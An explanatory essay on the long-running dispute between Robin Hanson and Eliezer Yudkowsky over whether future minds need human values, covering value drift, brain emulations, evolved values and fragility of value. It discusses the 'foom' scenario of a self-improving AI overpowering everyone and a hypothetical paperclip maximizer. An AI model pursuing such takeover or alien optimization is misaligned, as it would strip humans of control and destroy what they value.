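# Robin Hanson on Descendants with Alien Values, and the Dispute over Whether Value Is Fragile

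## The two writers, their shared blog and the terms of the dispute

Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky began arguing in the late 2000s, on a blog they shared, about how much of human morality the distant future must keep to be worth anything. They were still arguing about it in 2025. Hanson, an economist, expects the minds that come after us to want things we would find strange and often repellent, just as our ancestors would find what we want, and he thinks we should mostly accept this. Yudkowsky, an artificial intelligence (AI) theorist, thinks that a future shaped by minds with the wrong values will contain almost nothing of worth, and that one missing piece can be enough to make the values wrong.

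### The writers and their blog

Hanson is an associate professor of economics at George Mason University. According to his university biography, *Robin D. Hanson*, he has a doctorate in social science, master's degrees in physics and philosophy, and nine years' experience as a research programmer at Lockheed and NASA. He pioneered prediction markets, in which people bet on an outcome and the price serves as a forecast. He was also a research associate at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford centre that studied humanity's long-run prospects, until it closed in 2024. He brings his economics to questions about future minds. In *Prefer Law to Values*, Hanson (2009) considers what robots to want by asking what sort of immigrants a sensible country would want.

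Yudkowsky is self-taught and attended neither high school nor college. In 2000 he co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. He coined the term "friendly AI" for a powerful AI whose goals are good for people, and he has spent most of his career working on how to build one. More recently he has argued that nobody should build a superhuman AI with present methods, most prominently in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book he wrote with Nate Soares, the institute's president.

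The shared blog, Overcoming Bias, opened in November 2006 with the backing of the Future of Humanity Institute. A notice from that month, *Transhumanist philosophers want to help you overcome your biases* (2006), lists Hanson, Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom among its first authors. The official theme was how to hold truer beliefs in spite of overconfidence and wishful thinking, but the topics strayed from it. A few dozen people contributed, though Hanson and Yudkowsky wrote most of the posts, according to the blog's *About* page. Yudkowsky recalls on his own page about Overcoming Bias that he posted every day from August 2007. Early in 2009 he moved to a new sister site, Less Wrong, and transferred his old posts there. Hanson kept Overcoming Bias, which has been his personal blog for most of the time since.

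In late 2008 the two argued at length about *foom*, a scenario in which a single AI improves itself so fast that it soon overpowers everyone else. A program slightly better than its makers at designing AI redesigns itself, the new version does the job better still, and before long nobody can catch up. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts, along with guest contributions from James Miller and Carl Shulman. It begins with Hanson's post of 12 November 2008 about an imaginary company, UberTool, that uses its tools to improve its tools in private until it can burst out and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this had even a tiny chance of working. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, whose team built tools for building better tools, dazzled the profession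 in 1968, and lost most of its funding a few years later. Yudkowsky thought that even farming was too weak a comparison, and pointed to the arrival of human brains, which did take over. The dispute bore indirectly on values, because if one AI wins everything, its goals determine the future, whereas a world of many competitors leaves room for bargaining. The two subjects were mixed up early on, when Hanson listed fifteen factors that widen or narrow the gap between the best competitor and the rest, and called the post "Friendliness Factors". Yudkowsky objected that by "Friendly" he meant what a mind ultimately wants and does, however dominant it is, and Hanson reworded the post.

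Yudkowsky's main statement about values, *Value is Fragile* (Yudkowsky, 2009), came a few weeks later, on 29 January, just before Less Wrong opened. In it he addresses an unnamed opponent, "the one", who can easily imagine a galaxy full of agents nothing like us, absorbed in their own goals, and who thinks it bigoted to want anything else. Yudkowsky says such people are "trying to be cosmopolitan". He never names Hanson, and it would be a mistake to read this opponent as a portrait of him. But Hanson did object in the comments, writing that he had read and considered all of Yudkowsky's posts and still disagreed with their grand conclusion. He asked whether Yudkowsky thought the universe had been terribly lucky to produce human-like values in the first place.

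### What each of them holds

Hanson thinks values have changed enormously over human history and will keep changing, whether our descendants are biological or artificial. He argues that preventing this would take so much worldwide control that it would also stifle growth, and he prefers a vast, strange future to a small, familiar one. In his view, we can reasonably ask whoever comes next to share with us a workable law under which they leave us our lives and property.

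Hanson has fairly consistently treated AI as a side issue in this dispute. In a comment on Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon's paper *Intelligence Explosion*, Hanson (2012) wrote that their worries "depend little on how artificial will be our descendants". He attributed them to a more general pattern, in which faster change sharpens conflict between generations. His Quillette essay, *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), was published with a subtitle calling on us to free our artificial descendants to choose what they will become.

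Yudkowsky holds that a good future needs "detailed reliable inheritance from human morals and metamorals", where metamorals are roughly the standards people use to revise their morals. He thinks minds without this inheritance, or with nearly all of it but missing one crucial part, would most likely fill the universe with something dull and pointless, so someone has to keep control of the future's direction.

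Yudkowsky does not object to strangeness itself in his dispute with Hanson. He says he has no problem with a galactic civilization of beings who look nothing like him and pursue pleasures he can't begin to empathize with. He would count that as success. But he denies that such a civilization will come about by itself once the human values that would prefer it are gone.

### The main dates

- November 2008: the foom debate begins on Overcoming Bias. Hanson and Yudkowsky debate the subject again in person in 2011.
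- 29 January 2009: Yudkowsky posts "Value is Fragile". LessWrong's rerun of *Value is Fragile* gives the date.
- 10 October 2009: Hanson posts "Prefer Law to Values", a date that comes from the writer Richard Hanania, in *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*. The post responds to a workshop of AI thinkers who mostly agreed that future robots must have the right values, so it answers Yudkowsky's side of the dispute without being a reply to his essay.
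- June 2016: Oxford University Press publishes Hanson's *The Age of Em*, a book about a society of software copies of human brains.
- 2023: Hanson holds a string of recorded conversations about AI and the future. The podcast Bankless presents its own, Bankless' episode 167, as the sequel to a grim interview with Yudkowsky. Other partners include the AI researcher Katja Grace, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who announces theirs in *Robin Hanson and I discuss the AI future*.
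- 2024: Hanson begins to publish on what he calls cultural drift. He discusses his essay "Beware Cultural Drift" on a podcast, in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 235*, and gives a talk at the Manifest conference. A listener's outline of the talk, *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, has him describing himself as scared.
- September 2025: Yudkowsky and Soares publish their book on the 16th. Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, reviews it the next day.

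The 2008 debate is still a reference point. The host of a later debate with Hanson wrote in *Robin Hanson AI X-Risk Debate Highlights and Analysis* that he hoped to make his debate the authoritative follow-up.

### The vocabulary

A *terminal value* is something a person wants for its own sake, while an *instrumental value* is something she wants for what it brings. A commuter wants the bus to come because she wants to be home with her children, and if she could get home some other way, she wouldn't care about the bus.

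In practice, people have trouble telling terminal values from instrumental ones. The game designer Frank Lantz paraphrased several of the 2023 conversations in *Tales from the Drift Wars*. In one of them, Grace suggests that people want profit only as a means to being liked. Hanson replies that we don't know which is the means and which is the end, and that perhaps we want others to like us so that we can make profits. If he is right, it will often be unclear whether a large change in behaviour reflects a change in terminal values or only in the means of pursuing them.

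*Value drift* is change over generations in what the members of a lineage or civilization value, caused mostly by something other than argument. In marriage, for example, we care more about romance and less about devotion to family than the ancients did, which Hanson lists among the changes that would dismay them. Very few couples came to these priorities by weighing the case for each.

*Selection* is the process by which variants that persist and reproduce better become more common. Suppose one sect in a region tells its members to have large families and another tells them to have none. After a century, the region's average opinion about children will have changed a lot, even if nobody changed their mind. Biologists use the word *drift* on its own for change that selection does not cause, as when a surname becomes common on a small island because a few families happened to have many sons.

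Value drift is easily confused with *cultural drift*, Hanson's term from 2024 on. Selection can drive value drift. In the conversation with Grace, Hanson names selection as the major force behind past changes in values, because successful cultures persist and grow, and others copy them. Cultural drift is narrower. It means change in shared norms and values that selection no longer corrects, so that the norms tend to become harmful to the culture that holds them.

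Hanson also uses the word *descendants* broadly, to mean all later minds that inherit from us, whether through genes, culture or design. One kind is the *em*, short for whole-brain emulation, a software copy of a particular human brain that thinks and acts as that person would. An em made from a detailed enough scan of a tax lawyer's brain, run on a big enough computer, would remember law school and keep the lawyer's likes and dislikes. Hanson told The Jim Rutt Show that ems could copy themselves, and could run faster by paying for more processors. His best estimate is that the typical em would live at about a thousand times human speed, so it would experience a subjective century in the month or so that the em economy takes to double. Ems are hard to classify as either human minds or machine minds, since they start out with human values and then have a great deal of time in which to change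 them.

The *paperclip maximizer* is the standard example of an agent that would create a worthless future. It is a hypothetical powerful agent whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It would turn a city into paperclips if it could, without any malice toward the residents. A commenter on the LessWrong rerun points out that it would fill the universe with paperclips, not with more paperclip maximizers. Even someone who valued such a strange mind would therefore have strong reason not to let it loose. In Lantz's paraphrase, Hanson regards the example as a cartoonish extreme because he can't imagine an evolutionary setting that would favour such a creature.

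### Three questions that run together

People who argue about the far future often shift between four questions: whether values will change, whether the change would be bad, whether anyone could prevent it, and whether they should. The answer to one settles little about the others. A devout Roman in the year 300 might have foreseen that his great-grandchildren would abandon Jupiter, thought it a catastrophe, and had no means of stopping it, while his Christian neighbour could have made the same forecast and been delighted.

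The conversation with Grace, as Lantz tells it, shows how easily people slide from judging a change to describing it. Grace says it would be bad if most of the long-run future went to value systems that produce nothing she thinks is good. Hanson replies that human values have changed a great deal and will presumably go on changing. That may well be true, but it doesn't answer her, since a change can be both normal and terrible. Grace asks whether he is fine with anything, and later has to ask again what his own position is. His eventual answer is mostly about the prevention of change. He fears that humanity will coordinate globally to keep its descendants from changing much, stay in the solar system, and slowly decay.

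Hanson and Yudkowsky's forecasts are more alike than they sound, since Yudkowsky also expects a future that goes well to be beyond our understanding. They disagree about whether the change would be bad. Yudkowsky thinks that depends on whether human morals get passed on, and that if they don't, nearly everything of value would be lost. Hanson's position is less clear. He grants that our descendants will be very weird by our standards, treats that as something we must accept to have a large future, and says he has no principle for deciding which of our values, at what level of abstraction, we should insist on keeping.

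Prevention could mean freezing values or steering them. Hanson thinks a frightened world could freeze them, just as it held back nuclear energy. He is doubtful about steering. When Grace asks whether we should at least try to reduce the risk that our descendants forget what matters to us, he says this seems neither feasible nor fair. Yudkowsky wants to steer values, not freeze them. Hanson also told the research group AI Impacts in September 2019, in *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, that it was the wrong time to put a lot of effort into AI risk, partly because people would know more about the problem later. Someone could have agreed with him then about the timing while agreeing with Yudkowsky about everything that was at stake.

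## Why Hanson expects descendants to hold alien values

In the spring of 2023, ChatGPT had set many people worrying about "unaligned" AIs, meaning AIs that want something other than what their makers intended. Hanson replied on Overcoming Bias that our descendants were never going to share our values, with or without AI. He gave three premises:

1. Humans are culturally very plastic. Anthropologists have shown in detail how much people's values vary with the culture they grow up in.
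2. Cultures have changed greatly over the past 100,000 years, at rates that roughly track technological and economic change.
3. Those rates will rise greatly, by more than fiftyfold, in the next century or so.

Hanson concludes that our descendants will probably soon have values, beliefs and behaviour very different from ours. If the change comes soon enough, some of us will still be alive to meet them, and they will be more powerful than we are.

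### The growth arithmetic

Hanson expects this speed-up partly because of past growth. In the 2023 conversations that Lantz paraphrases, Hanson says the economy doubled about every 250,000 years when everyone foraged and about every thousand years under farming, and now doubles about every fifteen years.

| Economy | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous era |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 250,000 years | |
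| Farming | 1,000 years | 250 times |
| Industry | 15 years | about 67 times |
| Fifty times today's pace | 3.6 months | 50 times |

A fiftyfold speed-up would be smaller than either of the two jumps that Hanson thinks have already happened. A decade at that pace would bring as much change as 500 years at the present rate, or about 33 doublings. On the same figures, ten thousand years of farming brought about ten doublings, and industry since 1800 has brought fifteen at most. If values change in step with growth, one such decade could change them more than the whole period since farming began. Hanson's figures are loose, though. Later in the same post he imagines a decade with a thousand years' worth of change, which would take a hundredfold speed-up.

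Growth like that could not last long, since 33 doublings make an economy about ten billion times larger. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) expects the era of ems, when the economy would double even faster, to last only a year or two. He has only two past jumps to extrapolate from, but he also offers a mechanism. Factories today can make machines quickly, but a worker takes about twenty years to grow up and train. In an economy of ems, factories could make workers as fast as other equipment, so labour would no longer limit growth.

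### How wealth and work reshape values

Hanson uses a history of foragers and farmers to explain why growth should change what people want. In his account, foragers lived in small mobile bands without bosses and settled problems by talking until they agreed. Farming required people to accept rank, drudgery and self-denial, which did not come naturally, so farming societies used religion, honour, politeness and fear to make them do it. These pressures affect the poor most. Once industry had made people rich, many felt able to return to what came more naturally. In a 2010 post that Eugene Wei quotes in *Liberals versus conservatives?*, Hanson wrote that we "prefer to buy a forager lifestyle when rich". The main exceptions are school and the workplace, where we still accept ranking and orders because industrial wealth depends on them.

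In another post that year, *Forage vs Farm Future*, he used this history to predict that if we keep getting richer, our values will move toward those of foragers, with less war and cruelty, more promiscuity and more respect for nature. But if the future stays competitive, he expects values to later move back toward something like those of farmers. He reasons that our descendants will have to adapt to strange new conditions, and that farming societies are the ones that learned how to push people quickly into unnatural ways of life.

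Hanson tested the first half of this in *Staying Like Foragers*, a May 2026 post. He asked three language models to list 100 cultural changes in the West for each of four periods, and to score each change as a move toward forager ways, toward farmer ways, or neither. Among the changes the models could classify, the share that went toward forager ways was 37% between 1400 and 1726, 59% and 65% in the next two centuries, and 89% in the most recent century. This is roughly what he would expect if wealth drives the reversion. But it is weak evidence, because the models both chose and scored the changes, and his theory may well have been in their training data.

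Hanson's history is also very broad. The genetics writer Razib Khan called his method "thin" because Hanson takes a few coarse facts about human nature and history as given and infers the rest. Hanson credits a related theory in the historian Ian Morris's *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels*. A reviewer at the blog Bayesian Investor had hoped to use Morris's book to predict how values would change after the next big revolution, but could not work out how.

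Hanson told Mowshowitz that people mostly go along with changes in the world, and that argument is seldom the important force. Mowshowitz replied, in Lantz's version, that he was an exception. *Predicting Future Morality*, a forum post on the same idea, adds that attitudes probably lag behind circumstances, and gives the example of the sexual revolution, which followed the contraceptive pill. Advocates of free love had argued their case since the nineteenth century, but most people changed their behaviour only after the risk of pregnancy fell.

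New circumstances may explain when a moral change happens, but arguments may still help determine which of several possible changes people make. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith grants that Hanson has noticed something important, but suspects that he overstates how far values have moved from what people of the past would accept on reflection. Carlsmith also points out that the facts alone may not settle which changes count as rational.

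### What ems would want

Hanson's most detailed example of values changing without argument is the society of ems in *The Age of Em*. Ems start with human values, but employers choose which ems to copy and can copy the same one a million times.

Suppose two equally skilled accountants have become ems. One is comfortable with making *spurs*, copies that start work in the morning and end or retire by evening. The other finds the idea horrible. Hanson estimates that spurs cut costs by a factor of two or three, which makes the reluctant accountant that much more expensive for many jobs. Before long there are many copies of the first accountant and few of the second, so the typical em regards the end of a spur as something like forgetting an afternoon.

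Hanson expects this kind of selection to be severe. By the time about a thousand humans have become ems that compete for jobs, and about a thousand useful tweaks to their minds are available, he thinks nearly all wages will fall to within about a factor of four of the cost of running an em. Most wages will go to the thousand most productive *clans*, each consisting of all the copies of one human. Ems will perhaps work twelve hours of each subjective day. Compared with people today, they will more often be married, religious, conscientious and early risers, because such people are more productive. They will trust their clans more than we trust our families.

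In 2010, Hanson guessed that religious ems might more easily accept deletion when a better version came along, and he suggested "Onward Christian robots" as the new sensibility. A commenter doubted this, arguing that religious people are less accepting of death than the stereotype implies.

Hanson claims on the book's website that ems are "no stranger than we would appear to our ancestors". He gives no scale for measuring strangeness, so the claim is hard to check. His own assumptions also limit how strange ems can be. He assumes that brains are too poorly understood to redesign beyond a few tweaks, so every em is recognizably some human. Some people already work twelve hours a day and go to church. Selection would make such people typical, which is a large change in what a society values, but a much smaller one than creating minds with goals no human has ever had.

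He also assumes competitive markets with little regulation. Strong worldwide control of copying could prevent much of this, but he thinks the necessary surveillance would be hard to manage.

### Descendants who want descendants

In *On Evolved Values*, a December 2021 post, Hanson looks much further ahead. He thinks that if evolution continues long enough, our descendants will consciously and simply want to have more descendants. He calls this one of the most disturbing theoretical predictions he knows.

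Hanson starts from the fact that selection favours creatures that do whatever leaves more descendants in the long run. He then describes such creatures with expected utility theory, in which an agent has beliefs about how likely each outcome is and values that rank the outcomes, and picks the action with the best average result. A creature that selection has shaped well will act roughly as if it had accurate beliefs and valued having many descendants relative to its rivals, even if it has no such thought. For example, a newly hatched sea turtle behaves as though it wanted to live and breed when it crawls toward the brightest part of the horizon, which for millions of years was the sea. But creatures reliably act this way only in the kind of environment in which they evolved, and on a beach lined with hotels the same turtle may crawl toward the car park.

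Human values are also, in Hanson's words, "a big mess of opaque habits and desires". He thinks such values will serve those who hold them badly in diverse and changing environments. A mind that aims directly at the underlying goal can work out new ways to achieve it as conditions change, so selection should gradually favour such minds.

This is the weakest step in the argument. A mind can use such an abstract goal only if it can calculate what will help its lineage over many generations, and it may often do better by following a good habit than by acting on a sophisticated but mistaken calculation. Hanson says only that the simpler representation "seems likely" to do better.

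He argues that politics would not alter the result. If mobs punish anyone who breaks their norms, selection will favour people who please mobs. If a democratic world government decides who may reproduce, selection will favour people who gain influence over that government, and under an autocrat it will favour the autocrat's favourites. In each case, people please the powerful to have more descendants. The result would also be the same if whole communities or work teams reproduced as units, since the units would come to value their own reproduction and that of their parts.

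Hanson thinks many people misunderstand how this works for culture. Suppose you get more and more people to wear purple. That success may not last, because purple is only one part of a package that includes your genes, your habits and the institutions that let you promote it. If wearing purple does little for the rest of the package, and the rest is shrinking relative to its rivals, purple will eventually decline too. He applies the same reasoning to a person who builds a useful bridge in a way that reduces the long-run reproduction of whatever made her public-spirited. There will be fewer people like her in future, and he asks whether civilization is really better off overall.

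The only way Hanson sees to avoid this is to stop or nearly stop evolution, and he thinks the downsides of that are too great. Later the same day, he conceded that there may be many possible equilibria, or stable arrangements, and that in some of them the behaviour that maximizes reproduction may also maximize other things we care about. For example, honesty would spread if people trusted only the honest to raise children. He warns that such conditions may be hard to maintain for long, and that the equilibrium might drift toward supporting other values.

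In the 2023 conversation with Mowshowitz, Hanson says that if evolution had a single answer, it would not matter where anyone started. He thinks we can leave a legacy because there are multiple equilibria. This concession is bigger than he makes it sound, because the more equilibria there are, the less we can infer from the prediction in "On Evolved Values" about what our descendants will be like. They might all want descendants and still differ enormously in how they live.

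He gives no date for any of this, and it depends on selection remaining strong. The fiftyfold speed-up, by contrast, is supposed to arrive within about a century. The weak point in that argument is the claim that values keep pace with growth.

### Whether value change tracks growth

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, agrees with Hanson that technology has been the main force behind social change. The average society in AD 1000 was very different from that of 10,000 BC, and Garfinkel thinks the difference would have been less than half as large without technological and economic change. He argues that greater fondness for hierarchy and slavery followed, to a significant degree, from farming, and that nobody chose farming because of those attitudes. He adds that no generation really gets to choose the future as long as competition or random drift stays strong.

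Another participant in the discussion countered that for centuries far more people have been vegetarian in India than in China, even southern China, where the climate and crops are more like India's. Garfinkel accepted that such differences can matter and last, as with Christianity in Europe and Islam in the Middle East, but he thinks technology matters more over long enough periods.

His account supports a weaker premise than Hanson's. If values follow from how people live, they should change when growth brings a new way of life, and much less when it only brings more of the same, so they wouldn't change by the same amount with every doubling of output. Hanson's test with the language models told him about the direction of value changes but not their speed, because he asked for 100 changes per period, whatever its length.

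A large survey literature on values and modernization is associated with the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel. A former student of Welzel's, in *What can we learn from the empirical social science*, summarizes it as finding that value change is quite predictable and that a certain set of values tends to emerge under modern conditions. These findings support a link between values and economic change, but they count somewhat against the idea that values could end up anywhere.

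Human lifespans are a further difficulty for Hanson's forecast of very rapid value change. In his 2018 Overcoming Bias post on value drift, he wrote that new humans account for most human value drift. If so, the values of biological humans can't change fifty times faster, because a decade is less than half a generation however fast the economy grows. The values of ems could, since an em running at a thousand times human speed would live through ten thousand subjective years in that decade. Hanson seems to agree, because the website of *The Age of Em* says that human lives won't change greatly in the em era. His forecast is therefore mostly about artificial minds, even though he presents it as holding without AI.

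Hanson also makes his strongest statement about distance in the 2018 post. He wrote that the trend in values looks like a random walk, a path in which each step goes in a random direction, and that "we see no obvious limit to how far values can drift". A commenter asked how many dimensions the walk has. The number matters because a random walker on a flat grid is certain to return to the starting point eventually, while in three dimensions the chance is only about one in three, and it keeps falling as dimensions are added. Values surely vary along more than two dimensions, so a random walk probably would not return them to where they started. It would also carry them away slowly, because the typical distance grows with the square root of the number of steps, so fifty times as many steps carry the walker only about seven times as far.

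Another commenter noticed that a random walk fits badly with *The Age of Em*, where Hanson confidently predicts that values will move back toward those of farmers. It also fits badly with the prediction that evolution will lead our descendants to value reproduction. Perhaps values drift randomly when selection is weak and move in a definite direction when it is strong. Garfinkel similarly says in a footnote that random drift might become relatively more important if selection pressures weaken a lot.

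### Whether core values stay the same

Grace put a different objection to Hanson in 2023. It seemed to her that instrumental values change a lot, but that a set of underlying core values, such as experiencing happiness, has not changed much. She enjoys broccoli, for instance, and wouldn't mind coming to enjoy some other food instead, but she doesn't want to stop valuing having food she likes. A commenter on *Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk* made a similar case, citing examples such as a child's laughter, music, stories and spring sunshine.

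Hanson replied that the ancients didn't care much about happiness, compared with us. He also could find no principle for deciding where the core begins. Someone who likes a particular song might not mind losing it if people still like hip hop, or losing hip hop if they still like music, or even losing music if they still enjoy something complex and difficult that rewards skill. This is a fair problem for Grace, since a vague enough core can survive anything, but also for Hanson, since values described narrowly enough change every year.

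Hanson's own history of foragers and farmers gives Grace some support. If people went back to forager ways once they were rich enough to, after ten thousand years of pressure toward farmer ways, something in them had stayed much the same. He even says that our DNA makes forager habits feel more natural.

He has a better answer in the conversation with Mowshowitz, who had suggested that much ancient religion was transactional and that a worshipper of Apollo would happily stop once worship had no practical use. Hanson replied that most people don't think of their attitudes to marriage, children, nation and war as serving a function. Obedience to fathers may have spread because it kept farms going, but a dutiful son obeyed because he thought it was right. Obedience was a terminal value for him, something he cared about for its own sake, and it is lost if his descendants give it up.

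It is an open question how far such changes can go. Garfinkel thinks human biology creates at least very strong biases toward certain values. One participant in his discussion doubted that the values of humans 150,000 years ago, humans today and Hanson's ems differ much on an absolute scale. Hanson had written in 2018 that he saw no obvious limits to the values human culture can produce, and that genetic engineering and direct changes to em brains would widen the range further. If biology keeps core human values stable, it will do so only until people start to alter it.

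## Yudkowsky's argument that value is fragile

Yudkowsky is concerned with minds whose values human biology no longer constrains. Suppose someone builds or alters a mind so that it values all but one of the things people care about. He thinks some omissions would make the resulting future worthless to us, however well the mind did at everything else.

Yudkowsky's thesis in *Value is Fragile* is that the future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless it is shaped by a goal system that has inherited human morals and metamorals reliably and in detail. A goal system is the part of a mind that ranks outcomes and so determines what the mind tries to bring about. Yudkowsky says that a full defence would take him back through three quarters of his posts on Overcoming Bias, so the essay only sketches his reasons.

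Yudkowsky argues that human values are fragile as well as complicated. Some complicated things can lose a part without much harm, as a stew with twenty ingredients is still good if the cook forgets the bay leaf. Yudkowsky thinks human values are partly like a phone number, where one wrong digit connects the caller to a stranger. He grants that some losses would do limited damage, and claims only that more than one possible loss would, by itself, destroy all value.

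### Three minds with one part missing

Yudkowsky gives three examples. In the first, a mind has almost all of human morality but no boredom. It works out the best possible experience and replays it forever, everywhere it can reach.

In the second, a mind knows which feelings people most enjoy, but not that those feelings should be about something real. It feels as if it has made a great discovery, found the perfect lover and helped a friend, but it has done none of these things. Yudkowsky says it has become its own experience machine, a reference to the philosopher Robert Nozick's imaginary device that gives users any experience they want while they float in a tank.

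In Yudkowsky's third example, a mind values everything we do except subjective experience. It makes real discoveries, but nobody is there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky admits he doesn't know whether such a mind is possible, because consciousness still confuses him.

Not everyone shares Yudkowsky's reactions. In his 2024 essay *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith notes that a decent number of people, including some of his friends, hold ethical views on which endless repetition or a permanent experience machine would be fine. He also reports Grace's remark that these are quite specific ways for values to be slightly different. Three well-chosen omissions can't show that small errors are fatal in general, though Yudkowsky does sometimes suggest that they are. In a passage Carlsmith quotes, Yudkowsky imagines an exact thousand-byte specification of worthwhile happiness and says that the value falls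 off rapidly as you mutate the specification.

The missing experience came up again when Grace talked to Hanson in 2023. In Lantz's paraphrase, she says she wouldn't like a world where the only thing that happens is a number in a ledger getting bigger. Hanson replies that experience would be cheap to keep. If customers care whether their AIs are conscious, they will pay for ones that seem conscious, and the easiest way to make an AI seem conscious may be to make it conscious. He guesses that people would pay at least 5% more for a cook or chauffeur with an inner life, but Grace thinks they might prefer one without.

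Hanson's view that nobody will ever see physical proof of consciousness also weakens his answer. If he is right, customers would be paying for the impression of consciousness, and a manufacturer who found a cheaper way to give that impression would lose no sales. Markets might preserve experience, but only if it is the cheapest way to produce the behaviour people want.

### Why another mind would not develop the missing part

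One could reply to Yudkowsky that boredom evolved because it was useful, so any mind without it would get stuck and lose out to minds that had it. He answers that animals never evolved a general desire for offspring. Like the sea turtle that crawls toward the light, they have separate desires that happened to lead to offspring in the conditions where they evolved, and they pursue those desires for their own sake. As he writes in *In Praise of Boredom*, "sex is fun even if you use birth control." He thinks human boredom arose in much the same way, and that evolved aliens might or might not have acquired something like it.

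A mind without our boredom would still explore when that helped it achieve its goals. A gambler with ten slot machines and ten thousand coins, for example, should spend some coins finding out which machine pays best and then put the rest into that one. Computer scientists call this the trade-off between exploration and exploitation. Yudkowsky thinks the vast majority of possible goal-seekers would behave like the gambler, exploring only as much as was efficient and then repeating the best option they had found. People get bored, so someone who has found the best restaurant in town still sometimes wants to eat somewhere else.

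Commenters under the essay argued over whether this difference matters, using the example of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its scoring function had about 8,000 parts. One commenter said that you could throw them all away and reconstruct something as good from the single aim of winning at chess, and that human values are likewise implementation details. Another asked readers to imagine a Deep Blue that took joy in carrying out those 8,000 parts whether or not it won. If they were thrown away, this machine would lose everything it cared about, and a successor that played better chess would be little consolation. On Yudkowsky's view, humans are in the same position with respect to evolution.

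A very intelligent mind would not rewrite its goals just because they seem pointless to us, since it would use those same goals to decide whether to change them. A paperclip maximizer would start valuing novelty only if doing so led to more paperclips, and it would usually lead to fewer. In another passage that Carlsmith quotes, Yudkowsky says that when a belief is wrong, reality "hits back" at the predictions it leads to, which gives an intelligent mind a reason to correct it. Nothing comparable happens when a mind's goals are merely different from ours.

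### A taste for strangeness is a human taste

Yudkowsky says that he read the same science fiction as his opponents, in which narrow-minded villains enslave aliens for looking different and the heroes embrace them. He still agrees with the heroes that minds needn't resemble ours to be valuable. But he argues that someone who welcomes alien minds is still relying on human values.

He asks such a person to consider a universe of paperclips. If she would prefer a civilization of conscious beings who enjoy their lives, don't repeat the same experience forever, and go on learning and choosing freely, she has a long list of requirements. She may not notice them, because they seem too obvious to count as human peculiarities. Yudkowsky suspects that she doesn't imagine futures that violate them, so when she tries to picture a future with alien values, she pictures an interesting one.

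He makes a similar point about moral progress. People give up old rules because of some other standard they hold. A reformer who wants to abolish flogging appeals to mercy, and without any standards she would have no reason to prefer abolition to more flogging. Yudkowsky therefore thinks that a mind with none of our standards would change its morals without improving them, as we understand improvement. Those standards are in human brains, and no future mind will act on them unless it inherits them.

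Yudkowsky can therefore welcome a future full of incomprehensible pleasures and alliances and still insist that its values be inherited from ours. A woman who gets her curiosity from her parents may take up a science they can't follow, and they may be delighted. Metamorals also let descendants revise the values they inherit. It is much less clear how far they can revise them before nothing inherited is left, and Yudkowsky gives no measure of that in the essay.

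One commenter worried that human moralities vary enough that even a future with human morals and metamorals could horrify him. Someone replied that his horror probably wouldn't last long once he saw the place. But people can get used to bad things, so fading horror wouldn't show that the horror was mistaken.

### Whether the universe was lucky

When Hanson asked in a comment on the essay whether the universe had been terribly lucky to produce human-like values, Yudkowsky answered that he had already discussed this as a "moral miracle" that isn't really a miracle. We think evolution's winding path led to a fortunate result because we judge that result by the values evolution gave us. Creatures that evolved to care about something else would feel just as lucky about their own history.

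This deals with the coincidence, but Hanson also asked whether good values were unlikely only in the stage after ours. If every lineage approves of where it ended up, our descendants will presumably approve of their values too. Yudkowsky can reply that their approval doesn't settle the matter for us, since a paperclip maximizer would approve of paperclips. That reply is consistent, but it requires "almost nothing of worth" to be a judgment by our standards. Someone who thinks we should also give weight to our descendants' standards will not find that judgment decisive.

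Another participant in the thread rated how likely other minds are to share three human traits: something like pleasure and pain, an appetite for steady novelty, and a sense of humour. For an evolved alien species, the ratings were high, medium and low, in that order. The first was high because natural selection can arrive by chance at learning from rewards more easily than at planning. For a paperclip maximizer that arose from self-improving code or from careless programmers, the ratings were medium, low and low. A reader complained, with some justification, that the participant gave very little argument for the ratings.

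Even so, they are a problem for the thesis as Yudkowsky worded it. Aliens who evolved on another planet inherit nothing from human morals, so the thesis implies that their civilization would contain almost nothing of worth. A later commenter thought this must be wrong. He valued octopuses' lives much less than human lives but more than paperclips, and he thought evolution would probably keep reinventing creatures that feel something like pleasure and pain. Another reader disagreed, and said that if humans died out and intelligent octopuses went on to make art and science, the future would contain nothing of value, because no humans would be around to value it.

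A third reader imagined that humanity is certain to die out and that a switch determines whether an octopus civilization arises afterwards or nothing does. He would choose the octopuses, and would pay something to do so. Most people would probably do the same. If so, a future can have some worth without inheriting anything from us, as long as its minds arose in a way similar enough to how ours did. Yudkowsky's argument is more persuasive about designed minds than about nonhuman minds in general.

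### How a small omission becomes a large loss

Carlsmith says the broad lesson readers take from Yudkowsky is that if a powerful agent optimizes very hard for a utility function with even a small error in it, the result will usually be worthless or horrible. A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, and optimizing for it means looking for the outcome with the highest number. Applied to any two agents whose values differ slightly, the claim is that a future one of them has optimized very hard will be nearly worthless to the other.

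The best formal argument Carlsmith has seen for this is *extremal Goodhart*, a version of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. In the extremal version, two things are correlated over an ordinary range but not outside it. Among wild fruits, for example, sweetness is a fair guide to nourishment, so an ape that picks the sweetest fruit in the forest does well. If the ape could choose from everything a chemist can make, the sweetest item would be an artificial sweetener with no nourishment.

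A powerful optimizer searches a much larger space of outcomes than the one in which its goal and ours agreed. Carlsmith says that if the two goals are completely uncorrelated in that larger space, the outcome that best meets the optimizer's goal should be worth about as much to us as a random one, and a random arrangement of matter is worth very little to most people. He doesn't think the argument is conclusive, because it still needs an explanation of when and why the correlation breaks down.

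Competition for resources is part of the explanation. If something we value takes any resources to provide, and the optimizer gives it no weight, the optimizer will use all of those resources for other things, even for a tiny gain. How much we lose then depends on how the parts of value combine.

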